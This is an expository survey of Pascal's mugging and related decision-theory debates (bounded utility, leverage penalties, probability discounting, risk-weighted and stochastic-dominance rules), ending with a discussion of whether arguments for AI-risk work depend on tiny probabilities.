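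If someone's preferences are already definite, K is no more arbitrary than any other fact about what they want. We could offer them a choice between saving some number of people for certain and flipping a coin that would save an unlimited number on heads and nobody on tails, then ask how large the certain number must be before they refuse the flip. If they answer about seven billion, K is about 10 billion. But few people have a stable answer, and the designers of a machine would have to choose one.

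The right size for K also depends on how the agent assigns probabilities. Under the Solomonoff prior, a story that takes a billion bits to describe has a probability with about 300 million zeros after the decimal point. An agent with that prior could set K at 10 to the power of a million and still refuse the stranger. An agent that gives such stories a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, as Pascal does in Bostrom's dialogue, needs a K below about 10¹³ to refuse him.

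Someone who is unsure about K could average the utility functions for several values of K, but the result depends on how she scales them. If the best possible outcome has a utility of 1 under each function, the average has a limit of 1. If saving one life has the same utility under each function, a larger K means a higher limit, and the average may have no limit. Suppose she gives a probability of ½ to K = 10¹⁰, ¼ to K = 10²⁰, ⅛ to K = 10³⁰, and so on. The limits grow much faster than the probabilities shrink, so the average has no limit and she is open to Pascal's mugging again.

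### Muggings of bounded agents

A story posted on LessWrong in 2012 describes a mugging that works because the victim's utility is bounded. Her utility is 80 for living a billion years and 99 for 10¹⁰⁰ years, and it never quite reaches 100, however long she lives. She has already lived for 4↑↑↑↑4 years, so further life can add almost nothing to her utility. A stranger tells her that those years were a simulation and that she is only a billion years old. He offers to extend her life to 10¹⁰⁰ years for five dollars.

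He is almost certainly lying, but he is offering her 19 units of utility. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that he is honest, his offer is worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ units. If her memories are accurate, nothing she could buy with the money is worth even that much, so she pays. An agent that believes it is near its limit has little to gain if it is right, so its choices depend mostly on unlikely worlds in which it is far from the limit.

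Beckstead and Thomas show that this can happen without a mugger. They imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that past life was also excellent, but cannot completely rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of horror. The inhabitants can either give everyone alive a modest benefit, which works only if the official history is true, or give a few people a similar benefit, which works only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already almost as good as it can be, so a bounded agent may choose to help the few.

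The same reasoning could make an altruist selfish. Suppose a woman's utility is 1 − e^(−n/K), where n is the number of happy lives so far and K is 10 billion. If she believes there have been 100 billion happy lives, another one adds less than a 20,000th of what it would add to an otherwise empty universe. If she also thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that hers is the only mind that exists, she should care about three times as much about a benefit to herself as about the same benefit to anyone else. If she believed there had been a trillion happy lives, she should care almost exclusively about herself.

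Some readers of the 2012 story suggested, among other fixes, counting only future years, so that the woman always has up to 100 units to gain. But if the next 50 years provide 90 of those units, the rest of eternity provides only 10. She would then accept many days of illness in the distant future for one good day now, and would make a similar trade every year. Another reader replied that anyone who discounts the future has this problem.

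A more ambitious proposal was to divide the available utility among many levels, from an ordinary human life through thousands and then billions of years to infinite life, so that there would always be something substantial left to gain. The story's author objected that a civilisation at one of the higher levels would then devote nearly all its resources to a tiny chance of reaching the next, and very little to enjoying what it had. The author was still inclined to accept this, because even a tiny share of such vast resources looks enormous by today's standards.

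### Whether people's values are bounded

Yudkowsky's main objection to a bound is that "the utility function is not up for grabs". A utility function is supposed to represent what a person cares about, so a person who gets into trouble by caring about something without limit can't solve the problem by pretending to care less.

He offered his preference between two gambles as evidence that his own utility is unbounded. The first gives an 80.0001% chance of living N years. The second gives an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) years. He said he would prefer the second for any finite N.

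Suppose his utility for longer and longer lives approached a limit of 1, and living forever was worth 1. As N grew, the value of the first gamble would approach 0.800001. The second gamble would be worth 0.8 plus a millionth of the utility of a googolplex of years. That utility is slightly less than 1, so the total would stay slightly below 0.800001. The first gamble would therefore be better for some finite N, which contradicts his preference.

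This argument works only if living forever is worth no more than the limit that the utility of finite lives approaches. If the utility of finite lives approaches 1 and living forever is worth 2, the second gamble is worth at least 1.6 and is always better, although no outcome is worth more than 2. Without this assumption, Yudkowsky's preference is compatible with bounded utility, as one reader of an exchange about the gambles came to see.

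In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky suspected that he was an average utilitarian. Under that view, utility doesn't grow just because there are more people, but there is still no limit on how good a single long life can be.

Christiano proved that unbounded preferences conflict with a dominance principle. He doesn't think people can settle the question by declaring what they value, because someone can say "I have unbounded utility" without connecting the words to how they make decisions. If the statement describes preferences between gambles, those preferences have to be consistent, and his proof gives a reason to doubt that they can be. He doesn't consider every assumption of expected utility theory obvious, but he finds bounded utility much more appealing than the alternatives.

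Yudkowsky's principle is compatible with Christiano's proof when a person's considered preferences satisfy all the axioms, including those for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The function that represents those preferences is then bounded without any change to the person's values. When someone's firmest convictions violate the axioms, Yudkowsky would keep the convictions and look for a better decision rule, while Christiano takes the conflict as evidence that the convictions are confused.

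Mennen argues against the linear utility hypothesis, which holds that n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one, whatever else exists. In one example, humanity can either have a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people living long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of people, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would consider it crazy. Neither probability is tiny, so doubts about tiny probabilities cannot explain this reaction.

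One reader suggested that people compare the exponents, 100 and 102, and see little difference between the outcomes. This is plausible, and it weakens the evidence. The choice also seems bad because everyone alive today would probably die. In reply to a similar point, Mennen noted that if utility is otherwise linear, any fixed penalty for extinction becomes negligible when the populations are large enough.

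In another example, a person can choose to live a normal life for n more years, or to live one good year and then repeat it n times, losing all memory of it each time. Most people would choose the normal life even if the repeated year was better than average. This is good evidence that the value of a life isn't just the sum of the values of its years. It doesn't show that value is bounded, since someone could want an endless life full of new experiences.

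Mennen's strongest claim is that Pascal's mugging tests whether a person's utility is bounded. An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility would pay at any nonzero probability if the stranger promised enough, so anyone who would refuse at some fixed probability, however much the stranger promised, must have bounded utility. Mennen applies this to Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that he felt nervous about someone handing over five dollars at a probability of about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that payment would save a billion people on average, and an agent with utility linear in lives saved would not hesitate.

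But a person can feel nervous without refusing, and even a firm refusal would not show that utility is bounded unless the person maximises expected utility. They might instead follow some other rule, as several people who want to keep unbounded utility believe.

In the follow-up post, Mennen withdraws the claim that linear utility recommends paying. One possibility is that there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, and one of them meets an honest mugger who controls the fate of the rest. Taken alone, this favours paying. But it is more likely that all the copies meet liars, in which case paying costs an enormous number of them five dollars each, so refusing seems better. If we consider an even larger population in which 3↑↑↑3 copies meet honest muggers, paying seems better again. The answer depends on where the calculation stops, so Mennen concludes that linear utility doesn't give coherent advice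 about the mugger.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, cites McGee's bets in favour of a bound but relies more on introspection. Its author tries to imagine ever better utopias and finds that each improvement seems to matter less than the last, whether it adds more happy people or makes one person happier. Someone who cared only about paperclips would not find this, because each extra paperclip would improve the world by the same amount. The author allows that some people's values may have no limit.

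Introspection of this kind is weak evidence about numbers nobody can picture. One commenter found it the most persuasive part of the post but wondered whether it merely reflects how quickly people get used to pleasure. Another argued that K is hard to choose. A limit low enough to affect real decisions looks like insensitivity to large numbers, and a limit on the scale of 3↑↑↑↑3 makes no practical difference. The author placed the limit far above any future humanity could hope for, though not wildly higher, and said it was not meant to guide everyday choices.

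The second commenter also feared a "utility death", in which people who approach the maximum care less and less about each new thing until they are jaded. This fear confuses decision-theoretic utility with welfare. A person at 99.9% of her maximum utility can enjoy every new day as much as she enjoyed the first. The only difference between her preferences and a younger person's is that she would accept very little risk to get more such days.

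Someone who still wants unbounded utility could commit to a plan in advance. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* compares gambles like Lin's to Parfit's motorist case, since a binding commitment would prevent a loss in both. Needing such commitments isn't a decisive objection to unbounded utility, because even people with ordinary goals sometimes need them.

The author nevertheless prefers a bound as "safer and cleaner", because commitments are messy and may not solve every problem of this kind. The post had also described Savage's axioms, which require utility to be bounded, as fairly weak, but the author withdrew that description after a commenter pointed out that the axioms require preferences between all conceivable gambles, including physically impossible ones. The author replied that "physically impossible" usually means very unlikely, because our physics could be wrong,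 and could find no principled reason to ignore St Petersburg gambles altogether.

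## Adjusting the probabilities or changing the decision rule

Someone who thinks value has no limit can leave utility unbounded and instead assign lower probabilities to very large payoffs, ignore small probabilities altogether, or replace the expected utility rule.

### The leverage penalty

In a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to lower the probabilities. If one person's decision settles the fate of N people, only a handful of those N can be in that position, so before looking at any evidence, a person should put their own chance of being in it at around 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

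The penalty cancels the size of the mugger's offer. Suppose the rest of his story has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The chance that the listener can save N people by paying is then 10⁻²⁰/N, so paying saves 10⁻²⁰/N × N = 10⁻²⁰ lives on average. That is far less than the thousandth of a life that five dollars could otherwise save, so the listener refuses, whatever N is.

Hanson's penalty is better than simply declaring the mugger a liar, because it follows from counting how many people could be in a given position, which is a reason to believe it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, objects to assigning zero probability to St Petersburg gambles, because probabilities should depend on evidence and not on a wish to escape a paradox.

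The reason is less convincing when the mugger offers Pascal a vast number of happy days for himself, because the offer doesn't involve a crowd of other people among whom Pascal's position would be unlikely. *Pascal's Muggle* suggests counting the points in a network of causes and effects instead of counting people. This would cover offers of days of life and perhaps paperclips, but it requires Pascal to treat his decision as a random draw from all events, which is harder to justify.

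The leverage penalty also isn't enough by itself. If the probability of the mugger's offer is exactly 1/N, paying the five dollars saves one life on average, so the agent should still pay. And if the agent considers a separate hypothesis for every possible N, each adds one life to the expected total, which is then infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the Solomonoff prior's penalty for long programs. Each hypothesis then adds at most about as much as its program's weight, and because the weights add up to no more than 1, the total is finite.

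### Evidence that cannot convince

Pascal's Muggle is Yudkowsky's name for someone whose leverage penalty stops them from believing in a huge opportunity, whatever evidence they see. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and the Muggle puts the chance of being able to save so many at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself, but the Muggle still refuses. To make the offer likely, the evidence would have to be a googolplex times more probable if the mugger was honest than if he was not, which requires more than a googol bits of evidence. The brain receives perhaps a million useful bits a second from the eyes, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century. So a random fault in the Muggle's neurons would always be a likelier explanation.

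The same problem arises without a mugger, for example if a physicist discovers simple equations for dark energy that fit all the data from the world's telescopes. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and anything that affects humanity's survival now would affect them all. The Muggle therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit. An AI that dismissed good physics because of what it implied about the AI's own importance would have a serious fault.

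Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the Muggle can pay the mugger while still thinking he is almost certainly lying. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the offer is genuine. The probability that the offer is genuine then rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N, and paying saves a billion lives on average. The result would be the same if the mugger had offered to save far more people, so the agent responds only to the strength of the evidence. This behaviour is sensible, though it comes with the odd state of mind that made Yudkowsky nervous.

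Ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty for numbers on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who live before it begins. He puts the prior chance of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and someone who looks around an ordinary room on Earth gets far more than that.

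If the sky really opened, Yudkowsky would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a tiny probability, and would replace it instead of updating it. The imaginary mugger replies that he should then raise the probability now, since he already knows how he would react. Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent but thinks this is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power, which cannot work out everything its own beliefs imply. In *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, the LessWrong user mhampton doubts that replacing the probability is principled, because the evidence could be a hallucination. Someone would also have to specify when a machine should stop updating its probabilities and replace them. Yudkowsky called that part underspecified and the whole problem "wide-open".

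### Shrinking uncertain estimates

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an adjustment for estimates that rest on guesswork. A person starts with a prior distribution, based on experience, for how much good an action does. When they get a new estimate, they move away from the prior only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies.

Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the best guess is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

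adjusted estimate = X / (1 + s²)

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 | about 0.99 |

In the first three rows, the error is as large as the estimate, as it might be for a wild claim. The adjusted figure in these rows falls as the claim grows, so a mugger weakens his case by promising more.

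The last row shows a problem with using a normal distribution. A good study estimates that a project is worth 100, give or take 10, but the adjusted estimate is still below 1. Under the prior, a value of 100 is practically impossible because it lies 100 standard deviations from the mean. This is the Muggle's mistake on a smaller scale. The smallpox vaccine did far more than 100 times as much good as an ordinary medical project, so a realistic prior needs heavier tails, which make extreme values much more likely than they are under a normal distribution.

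With heavy enough tails, the adjustment no longer protects against the mugger. Suppose projects become only 30 times rarer with each tenfold increase in value, and that half of all estimates are correct while half are ten times too high. A project with an estimated value of 1,000 is then worth either 1,000 or 100, and projects worth 100 are 30 times as common. The adjusted estimate is 1,000 × 1/31 + 100 × 30/31, or about 129. By the same calculation, an estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ becomes about 1.29 × 10⁹⁹. The adjustment removes about 87% of every estimate, however large, so the option with the largest promised value still ranks first.

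To refuse the mugger, this agent would also have to think that a claim's reliability falls at least as fast as its size grows. That is plausible when the claim comes from a stranger in an alley, but it is an assumption about liars, and experience with ordinary charities doesn't establish it for claims of every size.

Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a prior that limits how much an agent can lose, but separates this correction to the agent's beliefs from the question of how to treat events that really do have a low probability and a high payoff. Even an agent with excellent probability estimates has to answer that question.

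### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolas Bernoulli's own answer to the St Petersburg gamble was to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the simplest modern version, called naive discounting, an agent picks a threshold, assumes that no outcome with a probability below it will happen, and maximises expected utility over the rest. The philosopher Bradley Monton holds that people should discount small probabilities in a similar way, and Nicholas Smith holds that it is permissible to do so.

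Kosonen's thesis collects several proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable men ignored. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks people may reasonably differ.

The older figures are too high. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. But a very low threshold leaves much of the original problem unsolved. With Monton's threshold and unbounded utility, a person should still give up any guaranteed payoff for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough one. Discounting does avoid recklessness in the strict sense, because no prize can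 make up for a probability below the threshold, but this makes it what Beckstead and Thomas call timid at that point.

Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to derive the threshold from the usual reason for following expected values, that they predict the average result of many bets. Suppose someone could take a bet every second for 60 years, each with a 10⁻²¹ chance of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. After 1.9 billion bets, the chance that none had succeeded would still be 0.999999999998. Sotala first proposes ignoring a probability if a person should expect fewer than one success from all the deals of that kind they could make in a lifetime.

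For example, suppose a life lasts 1,000 units of time. Action A takes 1 unit, has an expected utility of 2 and succeeds a third of the time. Action C takes 5 units, has an expected utility of 20 and succeeds one time in 100. Always choosing A gives a total expected utility of 1,000 × 2 = 2,000, and always choosing C gives 200 × 20 = 4,000. A third action, B, has an unimaginably large expected utility but succeeds once in 100 trillion attempts. There is time for only 333 attempts at B, so its value is treated as zero and C is the best choice.

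Sotala concedes that this threshold is probably too high, since it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts. One reader invented an "Inverse Lottery" to exploit it. Ten thousand people take tickets and each receives a dollar, except for one who must pay $20,000. Each player loses about a dollar on average, but someone who plays once would ignore the 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay. The threshold also makes decisions change abruptly. A person who will live 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years, but might devote their life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years.

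### One risk or many small ones

Whether a probability falls below a threshold depends on how someone describes the risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century has roughly a 1 in 5.2 billion chance of happening in any given minute. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a billion will therefore take precautions if it considers the whole century, but never if it considers each minute separately.

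The reader who invented the Inverse Lottery imagines an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers each disease separately can ignore them all and eat badly, but the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. The diet is equally dangerous whether the diseases are considered separately or together, so a good rule should give the same advice either way.

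*Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends adding up the risks and then judging the policy as a whole. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a person can decide to wear a seat belt on every journey without asking whether today's risk is large enough to matter. This works for seat belts because the journeys are alike and belong to one person. It is less clear what the policy covers in the mugger's case. The mugger's offer may be below the threshold if Pascal considers only his own life, but above it if he considers everyone who will ever receive such an offer.

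The problem also arises when many people share a risk. Kosonen describes someone who celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person enjoys the excitement and faces a negligible chance of being hit, yet the bullet will almost certainly hit somebody. If everyone ignores their own small risk, the shot is better for each of them, so ex ante Pareto implies that it is better overall. A person who discounts small probabilities must therefore either give up ex ante Pareto or accept the shooting.

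In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is approaching Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But if every operator ignores the tiny chance that their own system will make the difference, nobody fires. The operators could instead consider the chance that the whole group succeeds. Each operator's decision would then depend on what choices other people face, even people they cannot influence, which violates separability.

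*Humanizing Expected Value*, a forum post by Kuhan, applies the argument about the donor and the two charities to a career choice. Kuhan can become a doctor and save 500 of the five million people with a fatal disease, or become a researcher with a 0.1% chance of curing them all. Choosing research raises each patient's chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.1%, so every patient should prefer it.

A commenter replied that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving five trillion people has the same expected value, and asked how small a probability is too small to act on. From the patients' point of view, no probability is too small. If the doctor could save only 500 of the five trillion, each patient would still be ten times as likely to survive if Kuhan chose research. An altruist who ignored probabilities below one in a million would choose medicine anyway. But like Harsanyi's theorem, the argument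 applies only to a fixed group of people. It doesn't cover a mugger who promises to create people, because those people don't yet exist and so have no chance of survival to improve.

Another commenter put the line where the main question becomes "are your numbers actually right". This is a good practical test, but it brings back Karnofsky's problem of how to adjust doubtful estimates, and it doesn't justify ignoring a small but well-measured probability.

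### Better ways to discount, and money pumps

Naive discounting can even reject an obviously good bet. Pruss (2022) describes a game in which a machine picks a random whole number from −1 to some large N, and the player receives that many dollars. If N is 1,000, the game pays about $500 on average, and the player almost never loses money. But each of the 1,002 results has a probability below 1 in 1,000, so a player who ignores probabilities below that threshold ignores every result. Kosonen mentions a proposal to treat outcomes with the same utility as one outcome, which stops people from dividing a risk by adding irrelevant details, but it doesn't help here because every prize is different.

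Discounting can also violate dominance. Naive discounting treats a tiny chance of a prize as no better than nothing. Lexical discounting fixes this by using small probabilities to break ties, but it still violates dominance in other cases. Suppose one ticket has a 2% chance of paying $100, and another has a 2% chance of paying a random whole number of dollars from $101 to $300. The second ticket is clearly better, but each of its 200 prizes has a probability of only 0.01%. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 ignores them all and prefers the first ticket. Lexical discounting doesn't change this, because it considers small probabilities only when the options are otherwise tied.

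State discounting ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, some versions produce cyclic preferences, and others violate dominance in different ways. Tail discounting does better. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. In Pruss's game, it drops only a few of the lowest and highest numbers and gives the right answer about the two tickets. It also makes the agent refuse the mugger, whose reward falls within the ignored slice at the top.

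However, tail discounting is still vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have had for free. Suppose a woman ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and otherwise maximises her expected winnings. She has a raffle ticket with a 5% chance of winning $5,000. If she wins, the organiser will offer to swap the prize for a 1% chance of $1 million. She knows she would accept, because 1% is above her threshold and the gamble is worth $10,000 on average.

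Before the draw, though, her chance of getting the million is only 5% × 1% = 0.05%, which she ignores. The ticket is worth about $250 to her if she keeps the $5,000 prize and nothing if she swaps it. She therefore pays the organiser $100 not to make the offer, although she could keep the prize for free by turning the offer down.

The woman violates the independence axiom. She prefers the chance of a million to $5,000 when those are her only options, but reverses her preference when each is mixed with a 95% chance of nothing. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that discounting violates both independence and continuity, and that each violation exposes an agent to exploitation. One possible way to avoid exploitation is resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. The woman would decide before the draw to keep the $5,000 and then refuse the swap, even though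 she would think it the better option by then. Kosonen considers several such responses and still regards the money pump based on independence as a difficult challenge.

Lin's trip to Long Beach showed that unbounded expected utility has a similar fault, but that example requires a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes. The woman with the raffle ticket loses money on an ordinary bet with two possible prizes.

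Some philosophers would ignore outcomes that a person knows won't happen, instead of outcomes below a fixed probability. Pascal could then refuse the mugger because he knows the mugger is lying. Kosonen shows that this rule leads to the same trouble. Someone may know that she hasn't guessed all seven numbers in a lottery, then lose that knowledge when she learns that she guessed five correctly. She would then want a ticket that pays only for all seven, though it was worthless to her before.

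A person may also be unsure whether to ignore small probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that such a person should still act recklessly. This follows if they average the values the theories assign, as the woman who gave total utilitarianism a weight of 0.001 did, but not if they act on whichever theory they find more likely.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

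In Buchak's theory of risk aversion, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus the weighted gain in utility from each step up to a better outcome. The weight for each step depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that chance.

Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of a utility of 10, a 40% chance of 20 and a 10% chance of 100. The player is sure of at least 10, has a 50% chance of at least 10 more, and has a 10% chance of another 80. Squaring these probabilities gives a risk-weighted value of 10 + 0.5² × 10 + 0.1² × 80 = 13.3, while the ordinary expected utility is 23. The player would therefore prefer a guaranteed utility of 14 to the gamble.

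Squaring the chances doesn't avoid recklessness when utility is unbounded. Buchak's formula could avoid recklessness about gains if it gave no weight to chances below some threshold. But it would then ignore the best outcomes of each gamble, up to that threshold of probability, much as tail discounting does, and would have the same raffle problem.

Caution makes threats more effective. Suppose the mugger threatens a loss of N with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. A cautious person who squares the 1 − p chance of avoiding the loss values this gamble at −N + (1 − p)² × N, or about −2pN for small p. An ordinary expected utility maximiser values it at −pN. The cautious person therefore gives the threat about twice as much weight, and will pay the mugger at a lower probability of loss.

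A commenter on *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* proposed another cautious rule, Kelly betting, which sets stakes to maximise the long-run growth of a gambler's wealth. Kelly bettors never stake more than a fraction p of their wealth on a prize with probability p, so they would give the mugger at most a trillionth of it for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the prize. But the rule amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and that logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Another commenter described a mugger who demands 90% of someone's wealth and threatens to take all but a googolplexth of it if they refuse. A Kelly bettor would pay even if the threat had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real.

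### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

Tarsney proposed in 2020 that a choice is rational as long as no alternative stochastically dominates it. Kosonen explains that this rule becomes much more demanding once a person counts everything of value in the world and is uncertain how much there is. Without that uncertainty, the rule seems too weak to be useful. It would allow someone to take one dollar instead of a 99% chance of a million, because the million-dollar option is slightly more likely to pay nothing.

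Suppose the number of good lives elsewhere is uncertain, with a ½ × e^(−t/10) chance of being more than t below its median and the same chance of being more than t above it. Someone can save one life for certain or take a 20% chance of saving ten. If the lives elsewhere are ignored, neither option dominates. When they are counted, saving one life for certain lowers the chance of a very bad total by about 9.5%, because e^(−1/10) is about 0.905, while the gamble lowers it by about 12.6%. The gamble is also more likely to reach every higher total, so it dominates, and the rule requires it.

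A 5% chance of saving lives changes nothing in 95% of cases, so it lowers the chance of a very bad total by at most 5%, however many lives are at stake. The certain rescue lowers it by 9.5%. The gamble therefore cannot dominate the certain rescue, and the person may refuse it.

In examples like this one, the cut-off is roughly the value of the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. If the spread is a billion times that value, the cut-off is about one in a billion. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* reports that Tarsney suggests this figure for practical purposes. Unlike Buffon's or Monton's threshold, this cut-off comes from a principle that almost everyone accepts.

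However, the rule never forbids recklessness. Below the cut-off, it permits a person to pay the mugger or refuse him, and does not rank the two. With enough uncertainty about the background, the cut-off also becomes so low that the rule requires people to take absurd long shots. This is how Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley works.

It also gives no such guidance to people who care only about the difference they make, because their calculation leaves out the background. A commenter on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* recommends that such people maximise the expectation of a bounded function of the differences between the options' effects. The commenter admits that this rule violates stochastic dominance and may seem ad hoc, but still gives it a decent amount of weight.

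### Ranking gambles with infinite expected utility

*Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) addresses gambles for which the expected utility rule gives no answer. Goodsell keeps as many of the classical principles as possible, adds what is needed to cover these gambles, and proves that the resulting theories are consistent. Many other writers instead rule such gambles out, either by bounding utility or by denying that any single gamble can have unlimited payoffs.

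One rule that Goodsell examines, relative expectation theory, compares two gambles by averaging the differences between them. The ordinary St Petersburg ticket and the deluxe one, which pays an extra dollar if the first flip lands heads, both have infinite expected value. But the average difference between them is ½ × $1, so the deluxe ticket is better by 50 cents. The rule also helps the donor for whom giving to a malaria charity and burning the money both had infinite expected utility. If the same gamble would follow in the same circumstances either way, it cancels out, and giving to the charity is better because it saves lives.

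The comparison fails when the gambles depend on different coins. For Lin's two tickets, the differences in payoff are large in both directions and have no definite average, so a theory needs further principles to rank the tickets. It must also give up some attractive principles. Goodsell gives a proof that a countable sure-thing principle, the kind Lin violated, is inconsistent in this setting.

These extensions let unbounded utility compare options it otherwise couldn't and avoid contradictions, but they don't make it less reckless. Goodsell defines unbounded utility as the hypothesis that, for any probability, however small, some outcome is so important that it is worth sacrificing one's life for that chance of it. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis and believes the mugger might deliver such an outcome should still hand over the wallet.

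## Whether the case for reducing AI risk rests on tiny probabilities

Critics often accuse people who work on AI risk of falling for Pascal's mugging. They have in mind an argument, best known in Bostrom's version, that multiplies an enormous number of future lives by a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction.

### Bostrom's future lives

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, if civilisation spread through it. He assumed it has 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each instead powered computers that simulated human minds, there could be 10³⁸ such minds. Every second of delay in settling these stars would then mean losing about 10²⁹ potential lives.

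Galaxies last for billions of years, so whether civilisation survives to settle them matters far more than how soon it does. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling them.

His later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, starts with a smaller number. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives of 100 years each. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Including simulated minds raises Bostrom's estimate to 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, he writes, cutting the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives. That is more than any ordinary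 charity could save, and his figures multiply out to 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the number he states.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. One problem is that humanity has to survive ten million centuries to produce 10¹⁶ lives at Bostrom's rate, and preventing extinction in this century doesn't guarantee survival in later ones. If every century has a 20% risk of extinction, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk would raise the average to five. For the average to reach ten million, the risk has to fall to about one in ten million per century. Someone who thinks the risk is high today therefore needs a reason to expect it to almost vanish later.

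### Matthews's objection

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google and wrote about it for Vox. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post, quotes the reply he usually got when he questioned the focus on AI. The reply was that even a very small chance of reducing the risk outweighed global poverty, because 10⁵² future people were at stake. Matthews answered that this logic could justify almost anything, such as paying a wizard who offers to prevent extinction with a spell.

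Matthews also complained that people had made up the probabilities. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015) quotes his example of a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky founded. If the donation lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives on average. If it lowers the risk by about 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves an average of a ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell which probability was right.

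Defenders of MIRI correctly replied that Yudkowsky had posed the mugging as an unsolved puzzle and had refused to pay. But that reply doesn't apply to the people Matthews met at the conference, who did rely on the argument. Karnofsky had also come across supporters of MIRI who thought an infinitesimal chance of success was enough.

Alexander himself replied that 10⁻⁶⁵ is not a believable probability. It is roughly the chance that, in a given second, a tornado picks up a researcher, a meteorite hits him and a terrorist blows him up, after a tied election between two particular candidates and two lottery wins in a row. The chance that a donation helps prevent a disaster is surely higher than that.

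This is a good answer to the number Matthews chose, but the donation might also do harm, for example by speeding up AI research. Its value depends on the difference between its chance of preventing a catastrophe and its chance of causing one. As in the mugging, these chances are unlikely to cancel exactly, but the difference could easily be negative.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) has since called it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist. He now has much more trust in the people who predicted its importance. He does not take back his objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by 10⁵², and he doesn't need to, because his current reasons for taking AI seriously do not involve them.

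### The risk, the field and the individual

Participants in this dispute conflate three probabilities: that AI causes a catastrophe, that a whole field's work prevents it, and that one person's contribution makes the difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity if nobody tries to prevent it, and that 10,000 people working on the problem would lower this to 9%. The field then has a 1% chance of saving everyone. If that chance is divided equally among them, each person's share is one in a million.

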